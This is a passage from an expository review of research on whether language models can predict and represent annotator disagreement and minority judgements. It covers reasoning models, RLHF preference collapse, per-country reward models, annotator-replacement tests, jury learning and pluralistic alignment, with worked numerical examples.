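DistAlign = average of |p − p̂|

A lower distance is better. Suppose that 10%, 30% and 50% of annotators call three comments hateful:

| | Predicted shares | VarCorr | DistAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90%, 70%, 50% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
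| Model B | 32%, 30%, 28% | −0.95 | 0.15 |

Model A correctly ranks the comments by how much they divide people, but it predicts the wrong majority for the first two. Model B's predicted shares are closer to the actual ones, but it predicts the least disagreement for the comment that divides people most.

### Reasoning models on divided texts

The researchers tested the models on 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each dataset and on 200 texts that had strongly divided annotators. For each divided text, at least two annotators had disagreed with the majority, and between a third and half of the panel had chosen the less common label. The reasoning models predicted the split on these texts better than comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons, but chain of thought improved the chat models' predictions in 70% of comparisons.

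The next table shows the average distance from the annotators' split on the divided texts when the prompt contained no examples. The last column is for ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on 1,250 to 2,000 texts with several human labels each.

| | Chat models, direct answer | Chat models, chain of thought | Reasoning models | Trained ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
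| Hate speech | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Positive emotion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Without examples in the prompt, the reasoning models did worse than chat models with chain of thought on all five datasets, but better than chat models that answered directly on four of them. With five examples, the reasoning models came last on four datasets, and chain of thought helped the chat models little on average.

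A useful baseline for these distances is a model that always answers "50%". On the divided texts, it would never be off by more than 0.17, because the share of yes answers is always between one third and two thirds. Every average in the first three columns is larger than that. Models that give moderate percentages therefore score better on the divided texts, whether or not they can tell which texts are disputed.

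The results on random texts support this reading. People agree about most of these texts, so confident predictions are often right. Reasoning models predicted the split better than chat models in 62% of comparisons. On variance correlation, which measures whether a model can find the disputed texts, they did better in 40% of comparisons, which is not significantly different from half. The evidence that reasoning models are too confident on divided texts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are worse at finding those texts.

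None of the models reliably identified the items that annotators disagreed on. Averaged over model sizes, the language models' variance correlation ranged from about 0.06 for ambiguous emotion to 0.42 for hate speech. The better of the two trained classifiers reached 0.55 on hate speech, but both were close to zero on chatbot preferences, where the language models did better. Larger language models improved more at predicting the majority label than at predicting strong disagreement.

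### Why reasoning can hurt

Ni and colleagues read the reasoning behind the 40 predictions on which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 differed most. In 85% of these cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way. V3 paid more attention to how people with different backgrounds might react, which both models were prompted to consider. For example, V3 considered that people on the political left might take offence at a post attacking "the left", while R1 reasoned that the guideline did not protect political groups. The researchers suspect that training on problems with a single correct answer led R1 to look for one here too.

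Amin and colleagues also found that reasoning could make a model's estimates of a group's judgement worse, mainly because of what they call criterion drift. The model is asked how many people would find a comment toxic, but ends up judging whether the comment is toxic by definition. In one case, Qwen3 32B had to estimate how many non-binary people would find a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. It reasoned that the comment did not target non-binary people and answered 42%, but the actual share was 89%.

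In both explanations, the model applies a rule when it should be predicting people's answers, but the errors they imply differ. In the examples that Amin and colleagues give, reasoning lowered the models' estimates, which made some more accurate and others less. On average, 63% of non-binary raters found a comment toxic. Qwen3 8B estimated 79% without reasoning, so a lower estimate was an improvement. Qwen3 32B already estimated 61%, so reasoning moved it further from the true figure. Under Ni and colleagues' account, reasoning would instead push estimates towards certainty in either direction. If a model estimates 70% and the true share is 60%, lowering the estimate helps, but pushing it towards 100% hurts. If the true share is 95%, the reverse holds.

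They also differ on where the problem begins. Amin and colleagues mostly compared the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, while Ni and colleagues compared models with different training. Chain of thought improved the chat models in Ni and colleagues' study, so writing out reasoning cannot be harmful in itself. The prompts may also have contributed to the difference. Amin and colleagues' standard toxicity prompt defined five categories and five levels of toxicity, which could encourage a model to check a comment against the definitions. Both explanations rely on reading the models' written reasoning, which may not show what determined an answer.

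Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, provide a more direct test of the idea that rewarding single answers causes the problem. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and learns from the rewards they receive. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The only difference between the versions was the reward:

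| | Distance from the annotators' split | Accuracy on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.375 | 60% |
| Reward for favouring the majority's label | 0.477 | 70% |
| Reward for matching the full split | 0.192 | 74% |
| The same, with more weight on disputed texts | 0.181 | 77% |

The Jensen–Shannon distance used here is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. Rewarding the majority's label made the model better at finding that label but worse at predicting disagreement, while rewarding the full split improved both. So reinforcement learning need not make a model worse at predicting disagreement if the reward includes it. On a collection of emotional speech, however, rewarding the majority's label brought the model slightly closer to the annotators' split (0.580, compared with 0.640 without extra training). The experiment rewarded the majority's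 answers to the task, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was trained on checkable problems that had little to do with hate speech or emotion.

More reasoning from the same model usually makes little difference. Hu and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5 and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0. Chain of thought changed the scores of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 by similarly small amounts. When Ni and colleagues forced the reasoning models to reason for longer, the predictions rarely improved significantly.

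Choosing the prediction with the best reasoning does not reliably help either. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, tested this method, which works well in mathematics, on data from the competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. They predicted both panels' splits and individual annotators' labels. The reasoning model Qwen3 32B made ten predictions for each text, and another model graded every step of its reasoning. The prediction with the best-graded steps was hardly better than a single prediction, while a simple average of all ten was consistently better.

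The predictions often included a good one. Always picking the one closest to the human split would have cut the error by about a third on one dataset and by about half on the other three. But grading the reasoning did not identify that prediction. A sensible account of why people might disagree is compatible with a 60–40 split or an 80–20 one, unlike a mathematical proof, whose conclusion is correct if no step is faulty. Averaging works because it reduces the variance between predictions, as the error formula shows.

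These results come from models released up to early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The results suggest that researchers should compare a model's predictions with and without reasoning before relying on either.

### Predicting dissent and agreeing with it

A model can predict a minority's view without sharing it. Suppose that two of five annotators call a post hateful. A model could label the post "not hateful", agreeing with the majority, and still correctly predict that 40% of annotators will disagree. Another model could label the post "hateful", agreeing with the minority, but wrongly predict that 95% of annotators will do the same.

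Predicting that some people will find a comment offensive and agreeing with them for the right reasons both require a model to recognise what they might object to. A tendency to apply a label freely brings a model's own labels closer to those of annotators who use that label often, as may have happened in the 2025 study, and it could raise the model's estimate of how many people would use the label. Criterion drift makes the two tasks more alike, because a model that applies its own rule when asked about a group is in effect reporting its own judgement as the group's.

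But even an accurate percentage leaves out much of what a dissenter would say. In the panel of five, a reader can't tell from "40%" which two annotators dissented, why they did, or whether they would agree with each other about the next post. A group's average can also hide a minority within the group. If 60% of non-binary people find a comment toxic, the other 40% are dissenters too, and even a perfect estimate of the average wouldn't identify them. Whether such an estimate should replace the group's own testimony is a separate question of legitimacy.

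The value of a prediction also depends on how it is used. If a moderation system labels every post with a predicted share below 50% "not hateful", the two annotators are outvoted, as they would have been without the model. If the system instead sends posts with a predicted share between 30% and 70% to human reviewers, the two annotators' objection can still affect the decision.

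## What training and validation do to minority judgements

To train a chatbot, developers usually show annotators two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train on many thousands of these choices. They rarely use labels such as "hateful" or "authority". A dissenter's choice can lose influence both when developers combine the comparisons and when they tune the chatbot to produce the preferred answers. Researchers who then want to use the chatbot as an annotator may also reject it for agreeing with the minority rather than the majority.

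### From comparisons to one score

A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to give any answer a score. Developers then tune the language model to produce answers with high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which links the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, to the share of people who prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

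If 60% of annotators prefer A, its lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Anyone who knows this lead can still work back to the 60–40 split. But the lead is the same whether 40% of people firmly reject A or everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A slightly more often. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the same point about an even split, where one comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population without strong preferences from one divided between strong, opposing ones.

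Halpern and colleagues report that, before this stage, developers often reduce the votes on each comparison to the majority's choice, which makes the majority look larger. If three annotators vote on every pair, A wins 64.8% of the comparisons, and its lead grows from 0.41 to 0.61. Majority labels exaggerate agreement in the same way when researchers use them to train hate speech classifiers.

With more than two answers, a minority's favourite can get the highest score if the majority finds it tolerable. Under ideal conditions, the scores follow the Borda rule, which ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, C, B, and the other 45% rank them C, B, A. Answer A beats each of the others 55% of the time. Answer C beats A 45% of the time and always beats B, for an average of 72.5%, so C gets the highest score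 even though most annotators prefer A.

### How tuning enlarges a majority

Tuning pushes the language model towards high scores, while a penalty, β, discourages it from departing from the original model. If the original model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(y), the best possible tuned model gives it with probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

When there are two answers and 60% of annotators prefer A, this multiplies the original odds of A by 1.5^(1/β).

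| Penalty β | Odds of A multiplied by | Probability of A if it began at 0.50 | Probability of A if it began at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer, only a penalty of 1 reproduces the annotators' split. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula and puts the usual penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. In its example, with a penalty of 0.1, the model gives the answer preferred by an 80% majority 99.9999% of the time.

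In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse. Without any penalty, even a 51% majority makes the tuned model give only the majority's answer. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this, because the formula already assumes a perfect one.

The worked example also assumes that there are only two possible answers, that nobody rescales the scores, and that tuning continues until the model reaches the optimum. Developers can stop earlier, which limits the effect. A real model also uses the same parameters for every request, so tuning can't optimize the answer to each one separately. The example shows the direction in which tuning pushes a model, but not how far it has moved any particular chatbot.

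The outcome also depends on the original model, as the last column of the table shows. If that model gave the minority's answer 90% of the time, a penalty of 0.25 would leave that answer ahead, but a penalty of 0.1 would not. A model's existing tendency to agree with dissenters could therefore survive cautious tuning but disappear under more aggressive tuning.

Xiao and colleagues tested a different penalty, which rewards the model for varying its answers. They measured the distance between the tuned model's answers and the split implied by the reward model's scores. The distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model, so more than half of it remained in both cases.

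Slocum and colleagues give developers separate controls for the variety of a model's answers and for its closeness to the original model. With the right settings, a 60–40 split among annotators would in theory remain 60–40 in the answers. In practice, a compromise between those settings and ordinary tuning worked best, because answer quality fell with too much variety. The researchers suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. If annotators choose the worse answer by accident, increasing the majority's share of the model's answers removes those mistakes, but like a majority vote, it also removes sincere dissent.

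The tuning method may favour the majority in other ways. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) examines GRPO, a widely used method that rates an answer by how far its score is above or below the average of a group of answers. In its example, scores average about 0.8 for answers to a majority group and about 0.3 for answers to a minority group. An answer that scores 0.4 with a minority user is better than usual for that user but well below the joint average, so training would discourage it.

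The model's accuracy at choosing a user's next film from four candidates rose from 63.8% to 65.8% when the researchers instead compared each score with the past average for similar users. However, the illustration does not quite fit the standard method. By the paper's formula, GRPO compares several answers to one user's request, so it would not compare an answer for a minority user with answers for the majority. The cause of this small gain is therefore uncertain.

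### Acceptable answers that lose

A narrow lead for one answer is a poor reason to suppress another that most people would also accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such answers in Malaysia, where the year of independence can be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty participants rated answers to 107 requests about locally sensitive matters. Each request had three AI-written answers, and three participants judged whether each answer was acceptable.

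For 85 of the requests (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. A procedure that kept only one winner would discard the other acceptable answers. For a request about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against obligations to an employer.

The discarded answers in this count had majority support, so they are not minority judgements. We would also expect about 79% from generous raters. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated (65%). If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of requests would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence that the answers reflected different but sensible points of view.

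Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and a reward model does not have to favour one answer. If two answers are equally popular, they get equal scores, and tuning leaves their original odds unchanged. But forced choices can create a small lead, because an annotator who finds both answers acceptable still has to pick one. Tuning may then enlarge that lead, even if the annotator barely preferred the chosen answer.

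### Reward models for one country

Developers can also train several reward models, each on the preferences of a different group. Halpern and colleagues describe this as one approach to pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with differing values and judgements. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tries this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

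They started from a general reward model and trained a copy on each country's comparisons. Their own method concentrates on comparisons where the country's annotators contradicted the general model, but gives a comparison less weight as the contradiction grows. In the basic setting, a comparison counts 37% as much if the general model scored the answer the annotators rejected 1 point above the one they chose, and 5% as much if the gap was 3 points.

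The table shows how often the reward models gave the higher score to the answer that annotators preferred, averaged over the seven countries. Guessing would be right half the time. The last column covers only comparisons where annotators disagreed with the general model, so its score there is zero by definition.

| Reward model | All comparisons | Comparisons contradicting the general model |
|---|---|---|
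| General model | 58.6% | 0% |
| Trained on all of a country's comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Trained only on contradicting comparisons | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Contradicting comparisons, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Weighted, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

After training on all of a country's comparisons, the reward model still agreed with the general model on 73% of the comparisons where the country's annotators had disagreed with it. Training only on these contradicting comparisons made the reward model agree mostly with the annotators on them, but its overall accuracy fell below chance. The weighted versions avoided that loss. The tuned version had the highest overall accuracy, 0.7 points above the untuned one, but scored 12 points lower on the contradicting comparisons. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose the tuned version, which represents fewer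 of the country's distinctive preferences.

Oh and colleagues give strong contradictions less weight, both because these are more likely to be mistakes and to avoid entrenching biased or harmful views. Their method is designed to represent dissent from general opinion, but it gives the strongest dissent the least weight. The benefit also depends on the starting model. With the newer reward model Tülu 3, overall accuracy was 62.6% before any training on a country's data, 62.9% after ordinary training and 63.0% with the best version of the method.

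A reward model for Chile can still fail to reflect minority views within the country. The researchers acknowledge that national averages may hide such minorities. They also used only English-language data, so the results may not hold for preferences that Chileans express in Spanish.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Before researchers let a model label a dataset, they usually compare its labels with the majority's. A model that always gave the outvoted annotator's label would score very poorly. In HateXplain, it could match the majority on only about 51% of the training posts, because the three annotators disagreed about the other 48.7%.

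The replacement test in *AltRA-Test* uses agreement among annotators instead of a majority label. It draws a random sample of texts with three human labels each and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one label on each text with the model's and measures agreement again. The test runs this procedure 300 times, and the model passes if agreement falls by no more than a set margin in at least 95% of the runs.

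The margin lets disagreement grow by a tenth. If human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement may fall by up to 0.06. Because of this margin, 12 of the 71 combinations of models and datasets that passed had slightly lower agreement with the model included than without it.

The researchers also simulated ten annotators split between two groups, from nine and one to five and five. Each group had its own correct label for every text, and its members sometimes made mistakes. A simulated model that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it made more mistakes than the annotators. When the groups were very unequal in size, a model that followed the smaller one rarely passed, even if it made fewer mistakes than the annotators.

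To see why, suppose two groups give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question and nobody makes a mistake. The table shows the average share of pairs that would agree in a panel of three.

| Larger and smaller group | People only | With a model that follows the larger group | With a model that follows the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 80% | 87% | 33% |
| 7 and 3 | 53% | 64% | 38% |
| 5 and 5 | 44% | 48% | 48% |
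| 2 and 1 | 33% | 56% | 33% |

When nine people agree and one dissents, a model that sides with the dissenter raises disagreement from 20% of pairs to 67%, a far larger rise than the tenth that the test allows. The effect would usually be weaker in real groups, because they agree about many texts and ordinary mistakes also add disagreement.

The last row, which the simulation did not cover, is an exception. If each text has only three labels, a model that always matches the lone dissenter leaves the number of agreeing pairs unchanged. Such a model might therefore pass the test on many common datasets, although it would still lose points in a comparison with the majority label.

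Common acceptance tests would tend to reject a language model that sided with dissenters, especially when each text has many annotators and one group dominates. Researchers who chose their models with these tests would end up with models that follow the larger group. A survey of the models in use would then find little agreement with dissenters, even if other models agreed with them more.

The paper that introduced the test considers this the right result when the goal is to preserve what annotators have in common. When the goal is to represent different perspectives, it recommends running the test separately within each group. In its trial of this approach on 300 of the chatbot conversations in DICES, using the labels of 123 raters, four models passed with the whole panel, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6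 Terra failed only among Latino annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed there and in two other groups. All these failures were narrow, and a model that takes 13 tests has more chances to fail one by chance, so this is weak evidence that the models misjudge Latino annotators' views.

Testing within groups requires at least three labels per text from each group, and researchers need to know which group each annotator belongs to. This kind of testing therefore can't protect a minority annotator whose dissent has nothing to do with a recorded trait. Choosing panels with varied labels would not solve this, because the variation may come from a minority perspective or from careless work.

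For datasets without group information, the researchers propose a stricter version of the test, which also rejects models that raise agreement so much that a panel looks more united than it is. But this version would still reject a model that follows a small group and lowers agreement. The stricter test also needs much more data. With 200 texts, it passed only 36% of simulated models that were exactly as accurate as the people.

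### Deciding whom to ask

Developers also use language models to simulate people's preferences, because human comparisons are expensive. These simulations are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide whose real preferences to collect when a developer can afford only a limited number.

Their method gives each person a score, U, equal to one minus the average squared error of the labels that represent that person's preferences. It then repeatedly picks the question with the largest estimated benefit, which is roughly proportional to

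expected error × priority × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

A developer can raise the priority of a chosen group. The setting ρ controls how much extra weight goes to people the simulations represent badly. When ρ is −5, the same reduction in error counts about twice as much for someone with a score of 0.75 as for someone with 0.90.

The researchers tested the method on collections of artificial personas with known preferences. They replaced 20% of the simulated labels with true ones and trained a model on the mixture. This achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from a full set of true labels, compared with 50% to 59% for the best other selection method.

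The choice of whom to favour had a large effect on the training data. When the researchers doubled the priority of a chosen tenth of the personas and gave no extra weight to badly represented ones, that tenth received over a third of the questions. Its score rose by 9 to 10 points out of 100, while the average over everyone fell. The choice had a much smaller effect on the trained model. The researchers compared four combinations of priorities in two of the collections, and each of the three measures of how well the trained model predicted preferences varied by no more than 0.13 points. Choosing informative questions had a larger effect, with gains of at least 0.37 points over random selection.

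No real dissenters took part in these experiments, and the method could miss them. A person's true preference is unknown until they are asked, so the method estimates the simulation's error from other language models' predictions. Suppose the simulation and the other models all give a 95% probability to an answer that the person would reject. The method would estimate a squared error of about 0.05, when the real error is about 0.90, and would select someone else to question. The method by Mehrotra and colleagues for correcting group averages starts with randomly chosen human ratings, which gives it a better chance of finding people whose preferences all the models predict wrongly.

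## Whose judgement should a model reflect?

Suppose ten annotators judge a remark about a social group. Seven call it harmless and three call it harmful, including the only two who belong to the group. Researchers can't use accuracy to decide whose answer a model should give, because they normally measure accuracy against annotators' labels, and here the labels conflict.

The table shows what six proposals would output for this remark, and what somebody has to decide before each one can produce an answer.

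| Proposal | Output for the remark | Decision needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Harmless" | Who sits on the panel |
| Distributional pluralism | "Harmless" 70% of the time, "harmful" 30% | Which population to match |
| Overton pluralism | An answer that explains both views | Which views count as reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | The label that fits the view the user selects | Which views users may select |
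| Jury learning | Probably "harmless" if the group has 4 of 12 seats, "harmful" if it has 7 | Who gets the seats |
| Target-group prediction | "Harmful" | Which group the remark targets |

Majority voting also requires a decision about whose judgement to reflect, because the result depends on who is on the panel. If five more members of the group joined and all of them objected, a vote of seven to three for "harmless" would become eight to seven for "harmful".

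### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined the three forms of pluralism in the table in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Matching the ten annotators would mean answering "harmful" 30% of the time, but they may not resemble the population. If the group makes up 2% of the population and, as on the panel, all its members and one in eight outsiders object, the target would be 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.125, or about 14%. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a general chatbot has no obvious population to match.

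This form suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it works badly for moderation, because a system that randomly sampled its answers in these proportions would remove about three of every ten identical copies of the remark.

A model can also match the overall split but be wrong about who holds which view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a model that matches a population perfectly while reversing the opinions of its two groups. A model judging the remark might predict that three of the eight outsiders object and neither group member does. Its total of 30% would be right, but it would be wrong about both people the remark concerns.

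Under Overton pluralism, a model's answer includes every reasonable view. The approach is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call a view reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. They suggest that developers could survey people and set a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 25%, the objection to the remark would qualify in a population where 30% support it but not in one where 14% do, so the choice of population matters here too.

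A badly drawn window can create false balance by making a fringe view appear to have the same standing as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an argument that ordinary chatbots already partly achieve this kind of pluralism, because long answers tend to include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives directly, whereas an earlier system used one model to summarise the answers of several community-specific models. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works but found none meeting their criteria that tested this form of pluralism within particular subgroups, so there is little evidence on whether such answers include the views that members of a targeted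 group hold. An answer that explains both views also leaves a moderator without a decision about the remark.

A steerable model adopts the perspective that someone selects. This works well when readers choose what to hide from their own feeds, but less well when one decision applies to everybody. The person who wrote a remark could select a perspective that treats it as harmless, and the person it offended could select one that treats it as harmful. Selecting "the group's view" also assumes the group has a shared view, and two annotators aren't enough to establish that. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can turn people into stereotypes.

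Researchers disagree about whether personalisation is a form of pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* counts fitting a model to one user's values as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate aim, because predicting what one user wants does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Chochlakis and colleagues caution that models better adapted to individuals' emotional and moral responses could manipulate them more effectively.

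### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who runs a classifier decide whose judgement it should follow. That person fills a twelve-seat jury by specifying jurors' characteristics, for example four women or two Black conservatives. A program then draws annotators who fit, predicts how each would label the new text and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

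The next table applies the method to the remark, assuming a large pool of annotators in which every member of the group objects to it and one in eight annotators outside the group does.

| Seats for the group, out of 12 | Average votes for "harmful" | Juries with a majority for "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | under 1% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 7% |
| 6 | 6.8 | 55% |
| 7 | 7.6 | 100% |

When the group has six seats, the other 45% of juries are tied. The choice of jurors therefore affects the result most when the group has about half the seats.

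The rule for combining votes can matter as much as who sits on the jury. When Gordon and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, jurors gave ratings from 0 to 4, and an average of 1 or more counted as toxic. If the three objectors rated the remark 4 and the other seven annotators rated it 0, the average would be 1.2, and the remark would count as toxic despite the majority's view. If the objectors rated it 3, the average would be 0.9, and it would not. With averaging, the result depends on how strongly people object, which a yes-or-no vote does not record.

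The researchers asked moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to compose juries. The share of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original annotator pool, and the juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed on these comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. But the moderators' choices may not explain all of the difference in verdicts, because the jury system also predicted individual annotators better than the classifier did. A jury with the same mix of people as the original pool would have separated the two effects.

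Information about an annotator's group improved predictions much less than information about the individual. On the five-point scale, the ordinary classifier's predictions for individuals were off by 0.90 on average. Adding group membership reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the individual's labelling history reduced it to 0.61. This supports the researchers' decision to fill the jury with individual annotators instead of an average "Black juror" or "female juror".

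### Predicting the targeted group's rating

*When the Majority is Wrong* automates the choice of whom to consult. One language model identifies the group that a text may harm. Another predicts how each annotator from that group would rate the text, using the annotator's demographic traits and answers to a short survey about online experiences. For the remark, the system would average the two group members' predicted ratings and leave out the third objector's, because that person is outside the group.

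On the same collection of comments that Gordon and colleagues used, the system's average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. The system was weaker at identifying the targeted group, and even perfect predictions of a group's ratings are no use if it is the wrong group. In a check of 100 texts, the system identified exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly the right ones for 81%.

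The system also predicts how much the group's members disagree with each other. This could show whether two matching objections likely reflect a widely shared view or whether two other members might have answered differently.

### The case for giving objectors more weight

Once a dataset records the remark as "harmless", nobody who uses it can see that three people objected. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that a majority vote presents a contested judgement as the truth, and that models trained on it reproduce this false certainty. The loss is greater if the panel includes few members of the group. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of crowdworkers, who are mostly younger. A remark about old people might get ten votes for "harmless" only because the panel included no older adults.

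Keeping the three objections on record would solve this problem without giving anyone extra weight. A stronger argument is that members of the group may know more. Suppose that there is a correct answer, that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that annotators make independent mistakes. If the group's members are right 90% of the time and outsiders 60%, the odds that the remark is harmful are

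(0.9/0.1)² × (0.6/0.4) × (0.4/0.6)⁷ ≈ 7.1

or a probability of 88%, despite the seven votes against. But if outsiders are right 70% of the time, the probability falls to 33%. The argument from knowledge therefore depends on how large the difference in knowledge is, and a researcher would have to show that difference for the kind of remark in question.

*When the Majority is Wrong* cites some evidence for such differences. In a study of gang-related tweets, people who knew how the community used language made better-informed judgements than annotators without that background. The paper also cites a study in which annotators were less likely to find a text offensive if they learned that it was in African-American English. Giving informed annotators more weight could therefore mean removing fewer posts by members of a minority.

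The other argument is that the group has a stronger claim to decide because its members would suffer the harm. They need not be better judges to have this claim, just as residents may deserve a say about a road through their village without knowing more about traffic. But the person whose remark a moderator removes is also affected, so the claim is strongest when leaving the remark up could do serious harm and removing it would affect the writer little.

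Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) argue in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* that models should predict individual perspectives because this lets decision makers amplify minority views. Separate predictions for each annotator of the remark would show that both members of the group object, which a figure of 30% alone would not.

In Vitsakis and colleagues' own experiment on four datasets, a model with a separate output for each annotator predicted the panel's split less accurately than a simpler model that made one prediction per text. One dataset contained tweets about Brexit labelled by three Muslim immigrants and three other people, so the likely targets of abuse had half the votes. Vitsakis and colleagues reply that the competition's scores rewarded predicting the amount of disagreement, not the perspectives behind it. This criticism is fair, but a decision maker can't amplify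 a view that a model predicts badly.

### Objections and replies

Giving extra weight to anyone who disagrees would reward careless annotators as well as sincere ones. In this example, though, both members of the targeted group are among the three objectors. If three careless answers had fallen at random among the ten annotators, the chance of this would have been 1 in 15 (8 of the 120 possible trios). A single remark is weak evidence that the two objections were not careless, but the same pattern over dozens of remarks would be strong evidence. It doesn't explain the third objector, who may have noticed something that the other annotators outside the group missed or may have clicked the wrong button. *When the Majority is Wrong* accepts that only some dissenters are better informed or more affected than the majority. Its method gives weight to membership of the targeted group rather than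 to dissent itself.

A model that readily labels posts "harmful" would also agree with the group's members, but nobody would have decided that it should. If the next post contained a slur that the group had reclaimed, and both members considered the post harmless, the model's low threshold would lead it to label it "harmful" anyway.

Few developers consciously choose majority voting either. Halpern and colleagues point out that treating the combination of preferences as a statistical estimate hides a choice between rules with different moral trade-offs. This is a reason to choose a rule openly rather than rely on one adopted by accident. Gordon and colleagues suggest that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it. They also warn that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

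Predicting a group's answers could also give developers an excuse to stop asking the group, even though models are often less accurate about small groups. In jury learning, the "jurors" never see the comment being judged. A program predicts their votes from labels they gave to other comments, and they can't discuss the comment or change their minds. *When the Majority is Wrong* says that prediction should not replace recruiting members of minorities, and recommends using predictions to find texts to ask them about.

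Yet consulting people also burdens them. Suppose 100 annotators, five of them from the group, label 10,000 remarks about the group, and each remark gets ten labels. If two of those labels must come from the group, its five members have to read 4,000 remarks each, while the others read about 840 each. Much of what the five read may be abuse directed at people like them. They also have to tell a researcher that they belong to the group, and *When the Majority is Wrong* notes that this may be unsafe in a country that persecutes the group.

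These two objections conflict, because every label a program predicts spares someone work but also removes a chance to ask them. A compromise is to send the group's members only the remarks on which the program predicts they will disagree with the majority. If that is 500 of the 10,000, each member reads 200. They would also need to read a small random sample of the remaining remarks, to catch cases where the program wrongly predicted agreement.

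Researchers can also ask fewer personal questions. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, three facts about annotators predicted their ratings as well as a full set of demographic details did: their race, the types of social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. The last may partly measure how readily a person calls something toxic.

Finally, some minority views are harmful. Suppose the vote were reversed, so that seven annotators called the remark harmful and the three who disagreed were hostile to the group. Majority voting would erase their view as well, but that would be no reason to give it more weight. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. Vitsakis and colleagues concede that others could misuse their method, but argue that it would at least make such attempts visible. The case for extra weight must therefore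 rest on what people know or how a decision affects them, not on their being outvoted.

### A floor of shared standards

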